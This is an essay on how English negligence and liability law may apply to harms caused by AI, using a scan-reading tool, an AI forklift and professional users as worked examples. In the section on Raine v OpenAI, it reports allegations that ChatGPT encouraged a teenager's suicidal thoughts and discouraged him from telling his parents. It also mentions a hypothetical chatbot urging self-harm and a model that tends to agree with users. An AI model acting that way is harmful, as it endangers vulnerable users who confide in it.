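The patient whose tumour the scan-reading tool missed has no contract to rely on, and she can't sue the tool, because an AI isn't a legal person. If a radiologist employed by the NHS trust had carelessly missed the tumour, the patient could have sued the trust without showing that its managers did anything wrong, because vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, liable for a tort someone else committed. The UKJT concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for the mistakes of an AI.

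If a warehouse employee carelessly drives a forklift truck into a visiting lorry driver and breaks his leg, she commits the tort of negligence. Her employer has to pay for it even if it trained her well and had no reason to expect the accident. As the UK Supreme Court explained in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the employer in such a case commits no tort itself, but the law holds it liable for the employee's tort as a matter of public policy.

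The company then replaces her with an AI-driven forklift, which hits another lorry driver in the same way. According to Mishcon de Reya's account of the UKJT's reasoning, a company can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a tort, and the company isn't vicariously liable. The lorry driver must show that the company itself was careless, perhaps in how it chose or tested the forklift, or try to claim against the manufacturer.

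This can leave more people uncompensated even if the AI drives more safely. Suppose the human drivers injured ten visitors over five years, eight of them through carelessness. The company paid those eight, and the other two bore their own losses. If the AI forklifts injure only four people over the same length of time, and the company took every reasonable precaution, it pays none of them.

Vicarious liability still applies when an employee uses AI carelessly. If a shift manager turns off the forklift's pedestrian sensor to speed up unloading, she is negligent and the company is vicariously liable. Whittaker notes that the legal analysis is the same as for any other wrongdoing by an employee. But as a company automates more of its work, it has fewer employees whose carelessness could cause an accident.

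### Could an AI be a legal person?

The law already gives legal personality to things that aren't human, most obviously companies. *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper the Law Commission published in July 2025, gives the examples of temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and ends by considering whether some AI systems should have legal personality too.

The Law Commission lists three possible reasons for giving AI systems legal personality. Personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems an incentive to avoid causing harm. But developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and arranging for an AI to hold enough money to pay claims would be complicated.

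The objections seem stronger. A software firm could set up its scan-reading tool as a separate legal person with £5,000 in the bank, and a patient who won £600,000 would collect only £5,000. The Law Commission counts separating developers from liability as a possible benefit, but it has this effect. The incentive argument also assumes that an AI would behave differently if it could lose money, which would depend on how its developer had trained it.

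Even if an AI had legal personality, a claimant alleging vicarious liability would still have to show that the AI's relationship with the trust was employment or something close to it. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption said that vicarious liability had never extended to truly independent contractors. A tool that a software firm owns, updates and licenses to forty hospitals looks more like a contractor than an employee.

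The Law Commission made no proposal, and said it was not clear that any present system was advanced enough to justify legal personality. Its paper therefore doesn't contradict the UKJT's statement, which describes the law as it stands. The Supreme Court took the same view of existing law in 2023, when it ruled that an AI called DABUS could not be the inventor in two patent applications. The court said that an inventor had to be a natural person and that DABUS was not a person at all.

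### Treating an AI like an employee

Some scholars think the law should hold a business liable for its AI as it does for its staff, whether or not the AI is a legal person. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in 2020 for treating AI systems as agents and the people or companies behind them as principals, who would be liable without fault. The reasons judges give for vicarious liability make a good case for this. In a 2012 case about abuse at a Catholic residential school, Lord Phillips listed several. An employer is more likely than an employee to be able to pay and to have insurance, the employee is doing the employer's business, and the employer created the risk by giving someone that work. All of these apply to the company with the AI forklift. He also mentioned the employer's control over the employee, which is weaker for AI but has also become weaker for skilled human workers.

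Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable as businesses use more AI. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an internet forum, proposes that a company that deploys an AI should be liable for its actions as if the company had taken them itself.

English precedent makes the claim difficult. Judges hold an employer liable for the employee's tort, rather than treating the employee's act as the employer's own. They have not always required that the victim be able to sue the employee. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman who worked at a pub fell through a trapdoor that her husband, who also worked there, had carelessly left open. Spouses couldn't then sue each other in tort, but the Court of Appeal still held their employer liable. So Mishcon de Reya's version of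 the rule, which requires the other person to be liable, is slightly too strict. But the husband had been negligent, and the lorry driver can't call a forklift negligent without changing what negligence means.

It would also be hard to decide what counts as a careless AI. An employer is vicariously liable for an accident an employee causes only if it involves a tort. Ramakrishnan, in an article on foundation models in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, discusses this as the "baseline problem" of artificial negligence, and the Law Commission asks a similar question about AI systems with legal personality. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss ten tumours in every hundred and its AI tool misses four, but one of those four is so large that any radiologist would have seen it. The tool read that scan carelessly by the standard of a competent radiologist, even though it misses fewer tumours overall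 than the radiologists do.

The forum post's rule avoids the problem because it ignores fault. But it would make the hospital liable for the tool's blameless mistakes and not for the radiologists', which could give the hospital a reason to keep using the radiologists even though they are less accurate. The employee analogy is a serious argument for changing the law, but the UKJT's view is a much safer prediction of what an English judge would do under the present law.

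### Duties that can't be passed on

The patient may still have a claim against the trust for breach of a non-delegable duty. Someone who owes such a duty can pay another business to do the work but remains liable if that business does it carelessly. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the discussion of these duties is one of the most important additions in the final statement.

*Woodland* is the leading case. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. She claimed that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. Neither worked for the council that ran the school, because an independent contractor had supplied them, so the council wasn't vicariously liable. The Supreme Court held that the council still owed her a non-delegable duty, which Lord Sumption said "extends beyond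 being careful, to procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others".

He thought these duties should be exceptional, and identified five features that the cases share, apart from an older group about hazards and highways. The UKJT's example is an NHS trust that uses a third party's AI diagnostic tool. The table applies each feature to that example, with the scan-reading tool as the diagnostic tool.

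| Feature | The pupil in *Woodland* | The patient and the scan-reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection | A child of ten | Present: Lord Sumption names patients expressly |
| An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care and implies a positive duty to protect her | She was at school, in school hours | Present once the trust accepts her for treatment |
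| The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs the duty | She and her parents didn't choose the swimming teacher | Present: she can't choose who or what reads her scan |
| The defendant has delegated an integral part of that duty to a third party, along with its care of the claimant | Swimming was part of the curriculum, and the contractor's staff were in charge of her | Arguable: diagnosis is integral to her care, but the trust may only have bought a tool |
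| The third party was negligent in doing that very work | She alleged that the teacher and lifeguard were | Depends on whether the software firm was careless |

According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the UKJT considers the trust liable because diagnostic services are an integral part of the healthcare it has taken responsibility for providing. This reason addresses what the trust delegated, but not whether it delegated anything. The software firm never meets the patient and may not know she exists.

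*Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959) shows why that could matter. A piece of metal flew off a tool that a factory worker was hammering and blinded him in one eye. The manufacturer had made the tool carelessly, but the employer had bought it from a reputable supplier and couldn't have discovered the fault. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is non-delegable, yet the House of Lords held that this employer wasn't liable for the manufacturer's carelessness. Parliament changed the result for employees in 1969, but not for patients, so a trust could argue that it isn't liable for a hidden fault in a scan-reading tool it bought from a reputable supplier.

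The answer probably depends on how the trust uses the tool. If a radiologist reads every scan and the tool is only used for a second opinion, it resembles a piece of equipment. If the tool clears apparently normal scans on its own, it is doing the radiologist's job, and the software firm is closer to the swimming contractor. Lady Hale's reasoning in *Woodland* also helps the patient. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, she wanted to avoid one pupil being able to sue her school while another couldn't, depending on how the school had arranged the lessons. It would be similarly odd if a patient's rights depended on whether her scan went to a member of staff or to software.

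#### Who owes these duties

The duty covers only work that the defendant has undertaken to provide, rather than merely arrange. Deka Chambers' *Outsourcing of NHS services* (2020) describes a patient who suffered severe brain injuries after allegedly negligent treatment at an out-of-hours clinic run by a private company. The High Court held that the NHS body responsible for local services owed the patient no non-delegable duty. An NHS body that pays a company to run an AI skin-cancer clinic might escape liability in the same way. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption also approved an earlier decision in favour of a hospital that had sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory, because the hospital wasn't treating the patient.

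Most businesses that use AI owe no such duty to their customers or to strangers. Mandagere lists the UKJT's other examples as work on the highway that endangers its users and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) mentions prisons, care homes and schools. A warehouse worker hit by the AI forklift might therefore be able to rely on a non-delegable duty against the company, while the lorry driver standing next to him could not.

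### When nobody was careless

Suppose the software firm tested its tool on 50,000 scans, told the trust how often it missed tumours and trained the staff to use it. The trust chose and monitored the tool carefully, and the radiologist reasonably relied on it. The tool still missed the 9 mm tumour, and no engineer can find out why.

Lawyers' accounts of the UKJT's position on the trust's liability differ slightly. Mishcon de Reya report that the holder of a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable for harm it had to protect against, even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI. A&O Shearman report that the trust could be liable for "a fault in the tool" despite taking all reasonable steps. Both leave open whether the developer must have been careless. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which places the example at paragraph 36, calls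 the tool "defective", which it could be without anyone having been careless. Mandagere describes a trust that tries to blame the developer for the defect, which suggests that the developer was at fault. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin tie the duty to *Woodland* and say expressly that it covers harm from the contractor's negligence.

*Woodland* supports the narrower reading, under which the trust isn't liable if everyone took reasonable care. Lord Sumption made the third party's negligence one of the five features, and he described a duty to make sure that others take care, rather than to guarantee a good result. He quoted Lord Blackburn's 1883 judgment about a builder who cut into a wall between two houses. Under that judgment, the householder who hired the builder didn't have "absolutely to provide that no damage should come" to the neighbour's wall, only to see that the work was done with reasonable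 skill and care. Lord Sumption also warned against imposing unreasonable financial burdens on critical public services.

The patient could reply by citing a 1995 case, also cited by Lord Sumption, in which Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a hospital could be liable for a staff member's negligent act even if that person owed the patient no separate duty. She could argue that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, so nobody read her scan with proper care, and that it shouldn't matter that the reader was a machine with no legal duties. A court might find this attractive, especially in light of Lady Hale's point about equal treatment. However, Lord Browne-Wilkinson was talking about people, and a judge who accepted the argument would have to take the new legal step of deciding what it means for an AI to be careless.

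If the narrower reading is correct, the patient recovers nothing in negligence. The Law Commission points out that such gaps aren't unique to AI, since the law doesn't compensate every injury that people cause either. The courts may have to deal with the question fairly soon, since Melton reports in *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk* that patients are already bringing claims against NHS trusts over alleged technical failures of AI.

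### Sharing the bill

If the software firm was careless, the patient can recover all her damages from the trust, which can then try to recover some or all of the money from the firm. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a person who is liable for damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The judge sets a just and equitable amount, considering how far each party was responsible, and can order a contribution that covers the full damages.

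Suppose the trust pays the patient £600,000. If the trust did nothing wrong itself, a judge might well order the firm to repay the full amount. If the radiologist was also careless in spending only twenty seconds on the scan, the judge might hold the trust 30% responsible, and the firm would repay £420,000.

The trust can claim under the Act only if the firm is liable to the patient, which normally means it owed her a duty of care and broke it. Breaking a promise to the trust isn't enough. An indemnity in the trust's contract with the firm avoids this problem, because the firm can agree to cover the trust's liability even if the patient couldn't have sued the firm. Clyde & Co therefore advise healthcare providers to get robust indemnities when they buy AI tools. But the contract can also cap or exclude the firm's contribution.

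If a court did hold the trust liable when nobody had been careless, the trust couldn't claim a contribution from the firm for negligence. Unless the trust had an indemnity or the firm was strictly liable, the trust would pay the whole £600,000 for a mistake it couldn't have prevented. This is another reason to expect judges to prefer the narrower reading.

The trust also takes the risk that the firm can't pay. The patient still receives her full damages, whereas she would have borne the shortfall herself if her only claim had been against the firm.

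## Duty of care and breach for those who build AI

The software firm that made the scan-reading tool has no contract with the patient, so she can sue it in negligence only if it owed her a duty of care. This matters most when the radiologist reasonably relied on the tool and the tool was wrong. Clyde & Co explain that a claim against the clinician would then fail, and the patient would have to consider suing the companies that developed or supplied the tool. English courts have not yet decided whether such companies owe patients a duty.

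### How courts recognise a new duty

A judge first asks whether earlier decisions have already settled that people in the defendant's position owe a duty. The leading authority is *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a shopping street, and the men fell on a passer-by, Elizabeth Robinson, in the struggle. The Court of Appeal decided that it wouldn't be fair, just and reasonable to make the police liable. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong place to start, because people whose careless acts physically injure passers-by have long owed them a duty, and the same rule applies to the police.

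A judge needs to ask what is fair, just and reasonable only when the situation is new. Even then, the judge should extend existing cases only in small steps. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the UKJT expects courts to treat AI this way.

*Robinson* also distinguishes a duty not to injure people, which the law readily imposes, from a duty to protect them from harm that comes from somewhere else, which it is much slower to impose. This could cause trouble for the patient, because the software firm didn't cause the cancer. If the radiologist would have found the tumour without the tool, but looked less carefully because it had marked nothing, the tool made the patient worse off. If she would have missed the tumour anyway, the firm can say that it only failed to help. A judge might answer that doctors also owe a duty to diagnose diseases they didn't cause, because they have taken on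 the job. Courts would have to decide by analogy whether a company that sells diagnostic software has taken on the same job.

### The radiologist and the software firm

The radiologist has an established duty of care whether or not she uses AI, though what she has to do to meet it is a separate question. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the UKJT thinks courts will often treat AI simply as a tool of whoever controls it.

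The closest precedent for the software firm is probably *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had found a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a consumer with whom it had no contract. But Lord Atkin limited this duty to products that reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of examination on the way. The bottle was sealed and opaque, so nobody could have seen the snail, whereas a radiologist is there to examine the scan.

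The UKJT's test for the firm addresses this difficulty. As A&O Shearman set it out, the test has three conditions: the tool's output was likely to contain errors, human radiologists would struggle to spot them, and they would cause harm. An application developer that knew all this, or should have known it, may owe a duty. The second condition serves much the same purpose as Lord Atkin's limit. Any radiologist can see the mistake if the tool marks a rib as a tumour, but if it misses a tumour, she has no particular place to look and can find the error only by reading the whole scan as though she had no tool. Missed tumours are therefore more likely than false alarms to give rise to a duty.

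"Should have known" is important too, because without it a firm could avoid a duty by not testing its product.

Mandagere reports that the drafters cite the Canadian case *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995) to show how liability can be split between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product. A surgeon gave Susan Hollis breast implants in 1983, and one later ruptured. Dow Corning had received dozens of reports of unexplained ruptures but hadn't clearly warned surgeons that an implant could rupture during ordinary daily life. The Supreme Court of Canada held the company liable. A manufacturer can normally rely on the doctor to warn the patient, but only if it has told the doctor what it knows about the risk.

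Suppose the software firm's own tests show that its tool misses 4% of all tumours but 30% of those under 10 mm. If the firm publishes only the first figure, *Hollis* suggests that it can't blame the radiologist for relying on the tool to detect a 9 mm tumour. If it publishes both, its position is much stronger, and the focus shifts to the conduct of the radiologist and the hospital trust that chose the tool. An English judge doesn't have to follow a Canadian decision, but the reasoning fits well with *Donoghue*. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that developers of narrow applications "may often owe duties of care", and "often" seems about right for a medical tool sold to hospitals.

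### General-purpose models

A&O Shearman report that the UKJT thinks foundation model developers are unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of their models. These models have an extremely wide range of uses, so a claimant may struggle to show that the developer could have foreseen a particular one. Mandagere reports that the UKJT also thinks a developer may owe a duty if foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm.

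On A&O Shearman's wording, the exception covers uses that are unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Suppose the software firm tells the model's developer that it is building a tumour detector, and then barely tests it. The model developer probably owes no duty on that wording, even though the use was foreseeable. Bristows summarised the draft as covering unforeseeable purposes where someone further down the supply chain hadn't tested enough. On Bristows' wording, the model developer couldn't rely on the exception, because it knew about the tumour detector. This narrower version is easier to defend, because English law often holds two careless parties liable for the same injury, and one company's failure to test isn't usually a reason to excuse another.

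#### Which uses are unforeseeable?

If a company advertises a model as able to help with almost anything, it is hard to see which uses it could call unforeseeable. A developer that publishes its model's score on a medical exam will find it particularly hard to argue that it never expected doctors to use the model.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how generally the court describes the risk. Abungu (2026), writing about AI agents and American negligence law, predicts that claimants will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants may focus on the particular error. For example, a model developer could easily foresee that "a medical product built on this model will miss something", but not that "the model will shrink a chest scan and lose a 9 mm tumour behind the fourth rib", even though both describe the same event.

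English judges have tended to describe the harm in fairly general terms. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, which caused an unforeseeable explosion, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held that burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so it didn't matter that the explosion wasn't. The UKJT uses similar language about autonomous behaviour. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it asks whether "acts of the kind in question" were unforeseeable, so the test isn't whether anyone could have predicted the exact act.

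*Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), a journal article that draws on system safety theory, offers another reason to prefer general descriptions. It proposes treating AI hazards as a set of social and technical conditions rather than as individual wrong outputs with separate technical causes. Nobody can list every wrong answer a model might give a tired junior doctor, but a developer can foresee that tired doctors will use the model, that they may not check its answers, and that those answers will sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

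Foreseeability therefore protects foundation model developers less than the UKJT's wording suggests. The first of their two better arguments is that a popular model may affect almost everyone, and A&O Shearman note that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people. This argument is strongest for financial loss. It is weaker for physical injury, because car makers already owe a duty to the enormous class of people their cars might injure.

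The other argument is that somebody else chose the use and was better placed to test it. Matthew Lavy, the lead drafter, told the Law Gazette that "in the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI". This fits the scan-reading tool well, because the software firm knows about tumours and can run tests on scans, and the trust can decide not to buy the product. The argument is less persuasive if the model developer helped build the application. In a case about the chatbot company Character.AI, an American court allowed a claim against Google to proceed on the basis that Google had supplied a component. According to the blog AI Laws, the plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that Google had helped integrate its language model into the chatbot.

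#### Raine v OpenAI

Lavy's point is weakest when a company offers its model directly to the public. With ChatGPT, for example, there may be no hospital or software firm between the developer and the person harmed, who may be the only user.

Mandagere relates the UKJT's position to *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case about Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. They argue that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, owed a duty to put safeguards in place for vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised Raine more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family sued on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product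 liability and negligence.

The case is in the San Francisco Superior Court, a trial court, although Mandagere places it in California's Supreme Court. At the end of January 2026 a judge coordinated it with twelve others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Adam's father, Matthew Raine, had opposed the coordination. The order (Superior Court of California, 2026) also paused the cases until a judge had been assigned to handle them together. In July the claimants' lawyers expected the number of cases to reach 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central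 dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because OpenAI argues that strict product liability doesn't apply to services.

Negligence in England doesn't depend on that distinction, so a judge could go straight to the duty of care. OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a distressed teenager confiding in ChatGPT. Its point about crisis resources helps show that it took care, but also suggests that it expected such conversations, since it had trained or programmed the system to respond to them. A court would still need to identify the relevant risk. In a related federal case, reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Judge Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

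The harder issue in England would be the distinction in *Robinson* between causing harm and failing to prevent it. English law doesn't generally require people to stop others from harming themselves. It makes exceptions for those who have someone in their charge, such as police holding a prisoner they know to be a suicide risk. A court might well refuse to treat a chatbot company as having its users in its charge. The family would do better to argue that ChatGPT's replies made Adam's condition worse, which is closer to the ordinary duty not to injure people.

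#### A chatbot for mental health

APIL's *A response by the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers* (2026) asked the UKJT where liability would lie if a mental health chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves or others. The case against the chatbot's developer is easier here than in *Raine*, because the company has chosen to serve people who may be suicidal and so can't call the use unforeseeable. Its users may be the people least able to recognise a dangerous reply, and no clinician checks the chatbot's replies. All three of the UKJT's conditions for an application developer seem to be met if the company knew, or should have known, that such replies were likely.

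APIL raised the question in its comments on false statements, but "you would be better off dead" isn't really a false statement in the way a wrong train time is. The injury is physical, so the user or their family could rely on ordinary negligence law without having to show that the company had assumed responsibility for the accuracy of what the chatbot said.

Suppose the company built its chatbot on another developer's foundation model and never tested how it responds to suicidal users. The model's developer would argue that the company should have done that testing. This is reasonable if the developer had warned its customers that the model tends to agree with users in long conversations, but if it knew this and didn't warn them, its position is more like Dow Corning's.

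### Updates

A&O Shearman report that, in the UKJT's view, an application developer or anyone else in the chain may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already released software updates to deal with risks of harm. A company that keeps fixing a product stays involved with it after the sale, and its customers may come to rely on the fixes.

The UKJT cites *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023). Tulip, computer scientist Craig Wright's company, said that hackers had taken the private keys to a large amount of its bitcoin. It argued that the developers who maintained the Bitcoin software should write code to restore its control. The Court of Appeal held that the developers arguably owed fiduciary duties, or duties of loyalty, to bitcoin owners. One reason was that the developers exercised control by updating the code when they found errors.

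*Tulip Trading* is thin support for a duty to patients. New Law Journal's *Radical cryptoassets claim given go-ahead* (2023) reports that the court found only a "serious issue to be tried". The claim never reached a trial, and a duty of loyalty to property owners is different from a duty to take care not to injure people. But the UKJT's conclusion doesn't depend on that case. If a software firm tells hospitals every month that it has fixed the latest problems, a judge could find that it had assumed responsibility under ordinary principles.

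A&O Shearman object that the rule seems to punish careful developers. They ask why a developer would take steps to avoid harm if those steps increase its exposure to liability. Some readers have understood the rule to have this effect. In a checklist for start-ups, Robolawyer asks whether they are pushing security updates and "therefore taking on the additional responsibilities".

A&O Shearman reply that a developer that doesn't update its product takes a bigger risk, because more people will be hurt and, if a court finds a duty anyway, the failure to update may itself be a breach. The table tests this reply with invented figures: ten patients are injured without updates and two with them, each claim is worth £500,000, and every patient wins if there is a duty.

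| Developer | Updates? | Patients injured | Chance that a court finds a duty | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that sells a medical tool | No | 10 | 60% | £3m |
| Firm that sells a medical tool | Yes | 2 | 80% | £800,000 |
| Volunteer who gave a model away | No | 10 | 2% | £100,000 |
| Volunteer who gave a model away | Yes | 2 | 40% | £400,000 |

The reply works for the firm, which would probably owe a duty in any case, but not for the volunteer, whose best protection is to publish the model and never change it. The volunteer's risk is probably smaller in practice, because someone who fixes a fault properly is less likely to have broken any duty. Lawyers raised a similar worry about *Tulip Trading*, which New Law Journal describes as a potential deterrent to open-source coding.

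### Judging care in a system that learned

A developer that owes a duty of care only has to take reasonable care. A machine-learning system usually has no faulty line of code for an expert to criticise. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the UKJT accepts it may be difficult to judge the care that went into software whose workings are opaque even to its developers.

According to Mandagere, the UKJT's solution is to focus on the data developers used to train the system and how they tested its outputs. The drafters cite *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about a trading program, but that program followed fixed rules and the dispute was about mistake in contract, so the decision doesn't settle how to judge care in machine learning. It supports only the more general idea of looking at who set up a system and what they knew at the time.

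Bristows also list as matters for the court the design of guardrails and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all. Guardrails are limits on what a system will do. For example, the scan-reading tool might reject scans from any type of machine missing from its training data.

#### Testing

Testing is likely to produce the most useful evidence, because an expert can assess it without knowing how the system works. Suppose the software firm tested its tool on 2,000 scans, only 12 of which showed a tumour under 10 mm, and the tool found all 12. A tool that misses one small tumour in five would still do this about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The patient's expert could say that 12 scans were far too few, particularly if the firm already had hundreds more in its archive. A test on 300 small tumours would almost certainly have exposed a tool that poor.

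Where developers test an AI system matters as well as how much they test it. Robolawyer describes an example in the draft in which a factory robot, whose maker skipped real-world testing, fails to recognise a wheelchair user and causes physical harm. The maker would probably be negligent. It needs only to have realised that wheelchair users work in and visit factories and that a simulation might leave them out, even if it didn't foresee exactly how the robot would misread a wheelchair.

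#### Standards and the choice of model

Industry guidance, such as the material collected by the AI Standards Hub, will give judges a "useful yardstick" (quoted in Mandagere). Following a recognised standard is good evidence of care, and a developer that ignored one will have to explain why. But some standards won't help much with a particular accident. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed tumours for a diagnostic tool, so courts will have to rely on expert witnesses for that.

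The court may also ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to select a model. Suppose the software firm chose a foundation model that shrinks images, although a rival that kept the full detail would have cost 2p more per scan. At 200,000 scans a year, the firm saved £4,000. English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost of preventing it, and £4,000 is very little compared with a missed cancer. The firm would have a better defence if the rival model had been slower and missed more of the large tumours.

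#### Failures nobody could have predicted

AI systems can meet the objective they were given in ways their developers didn't expect. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong.

Under orthodox law, courts judge negligence by what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody knew in 1947 that this could happen, so the hospital wasn't negligent. Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles".

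The same case shows why the defence weakens over time, since a hospital that stored ampoules that way in 1954 would have been careless. Suppose the scan-reading tool learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from and used that as a clue to whether the patient had cancer. A court might once have excused a developer for missing this. But researchers showed in 2018 that models for reading chest X-rays can detect which hospital an X-ray came from, so a competent developer would now test for it with scans from hospitals that weren't in the training data.

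A claimant could go further and argue that every developer now knows that AI fails in unexpected ways, so no failure is unforeseeable. The argument has some merit, because a developer that knows it can't predict how its system will fail can still limit what the system does, monitor it after release and tell customers to check its work. But the argument can't establish negligence by itself. If a general awareness that something might go wrong were enough, developers would be liable however careful they had been, which would amount to strict liability.

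In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course in which American courts would bring into negligence a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which lets a claimant rely on the failure itself without identifying a specific defect. The doctrine would apply when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. English judges already have a similar but weaker rule. When something under the defendant's control causes an accident that doesn't normally happen if people take care, such as a sack of sugar falling from a warehouse, they can infer negligence unless the defendant explains it. A chatbot that urges a child to harm himself might fit that description, but a missed 9 mm tumour doesn't, because even a carefully built tool will miss some tumours.

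## When professionals are negligent for using AI, or for not using it

The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care, whether or not the developer of the scan-reading tool does too. A claim against her depends on whether she met the professional standard, which English courts take mainly from two medical cases.

In 1954 John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors would have used one, but others thought the drug had its own dangers. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the same field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords qualified the test by holding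 that a judge can reject the experts' opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis, though it expected this to be rare.

Clyde & Co report that the final statement applies the same standard to AI, and that what it requires will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". For example, some radiologists might read each scan before looking at the tool's marks, while others look at the marks first and then read the whole scan. Both groups would have sensible reasons, so a radiologist in either would probably meet the standard. But if some radiologists looked only at the places the tool had marked, a judge could reject the practice under *Bolitho*, however common it was, because they would overlook any tumour the tool had missed.

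CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* describes a case without AI in which an English court rejected a similar short cut. The claim concerned a hip disorder on X-rays that radiologists had been checking for something else. One expert suggested that they didn't need to review the whole image, and the court said he was wrong.

The UKJT applies the ordinary standard because it regards AI used by a professional as a tool. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the UKJT thinks the question of whether and how to use AI is the same as for any other tool. For example, a surveyor who misses damp can't excuse the mistake by blaming her software, just as she couldn't by blaming her damp meter.

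The comparison with a damp meter is less exact when AI writes the advice, because that is work a trainee might do. A law firm is vicariously liable for a trainee's careless mistake but not for an AI's, so the client may have no claim in negligence if the solicitor took reasonable care in choosing the system and checking its work.

The contract with the client may require more than reasonable care. Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert* reports that some clients prefer to prohibit AI. A solicitor who uses AI despite a ban in the contract breaches it, however carefully she checks the results.

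### Six ways of falling short

Mandagere sets out all six failings that the statement lists. Mills & Reeve report that the July text puts more emphasis than the draft on due diligence, checking outputs and keeping up with professional standards.

A professional may be negligent if they fail to do due diligence on a system before using it for client work. The UKJT thinks such a failure is especially likely to be a breach if the system is new or the provider is untested. Suppose an accountant sees a demonstration of tax software from a four-month-old company and uses it to prepare a client's return the next day. The software applies last year's allowance, and the client has to pay a penalty. The accountant could have asked how the supplier updates its tax rates.

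Testing is a separate requirement, because a good product may still be wrong for the job. A law firm might test a lease-reading tool on fifty modern leases, find no mistakes, and then use it on 4,000 leases, half of them from the 1970s with handwritten changes. If the tool can't read handwriting and misses a tenant's right to leave early, the firm's test was inadequate, even if the tool has a good reputation.

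Professionals must also understand the system well enough to explain it to the client in broad terms. For example, a surveyor might not know that her valuation model was trained only on house sales from before a fall in prices, and a lender might lose money as a result. Clyde & Co say such ignorance is likely to support an argument that the professional could not have exercised reasonable care. A professional needs to know what the system is good at and how it tends to fail, but the UKJT can't mean that she must explain each output, since often nobody can.

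Failing to tell a client about the use of AI is harder to turn into a negligence claim. Mandagere gives the UKJT's example of a lawyer who uses AI to assess a claim's prospects without telling the client, which is likely to be a breach of duty. But negligence requires loss, and if the assessment was sound, the client has probably lost nothing. If the AI gave a hopeless claim a 70% chance of success and the client spent £150,000 on it, the client can sue over the bad advice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the UKJT doesn't think transparency absolves a professional who falls short, so telling the client about the AI wouldn't have excused that advice.

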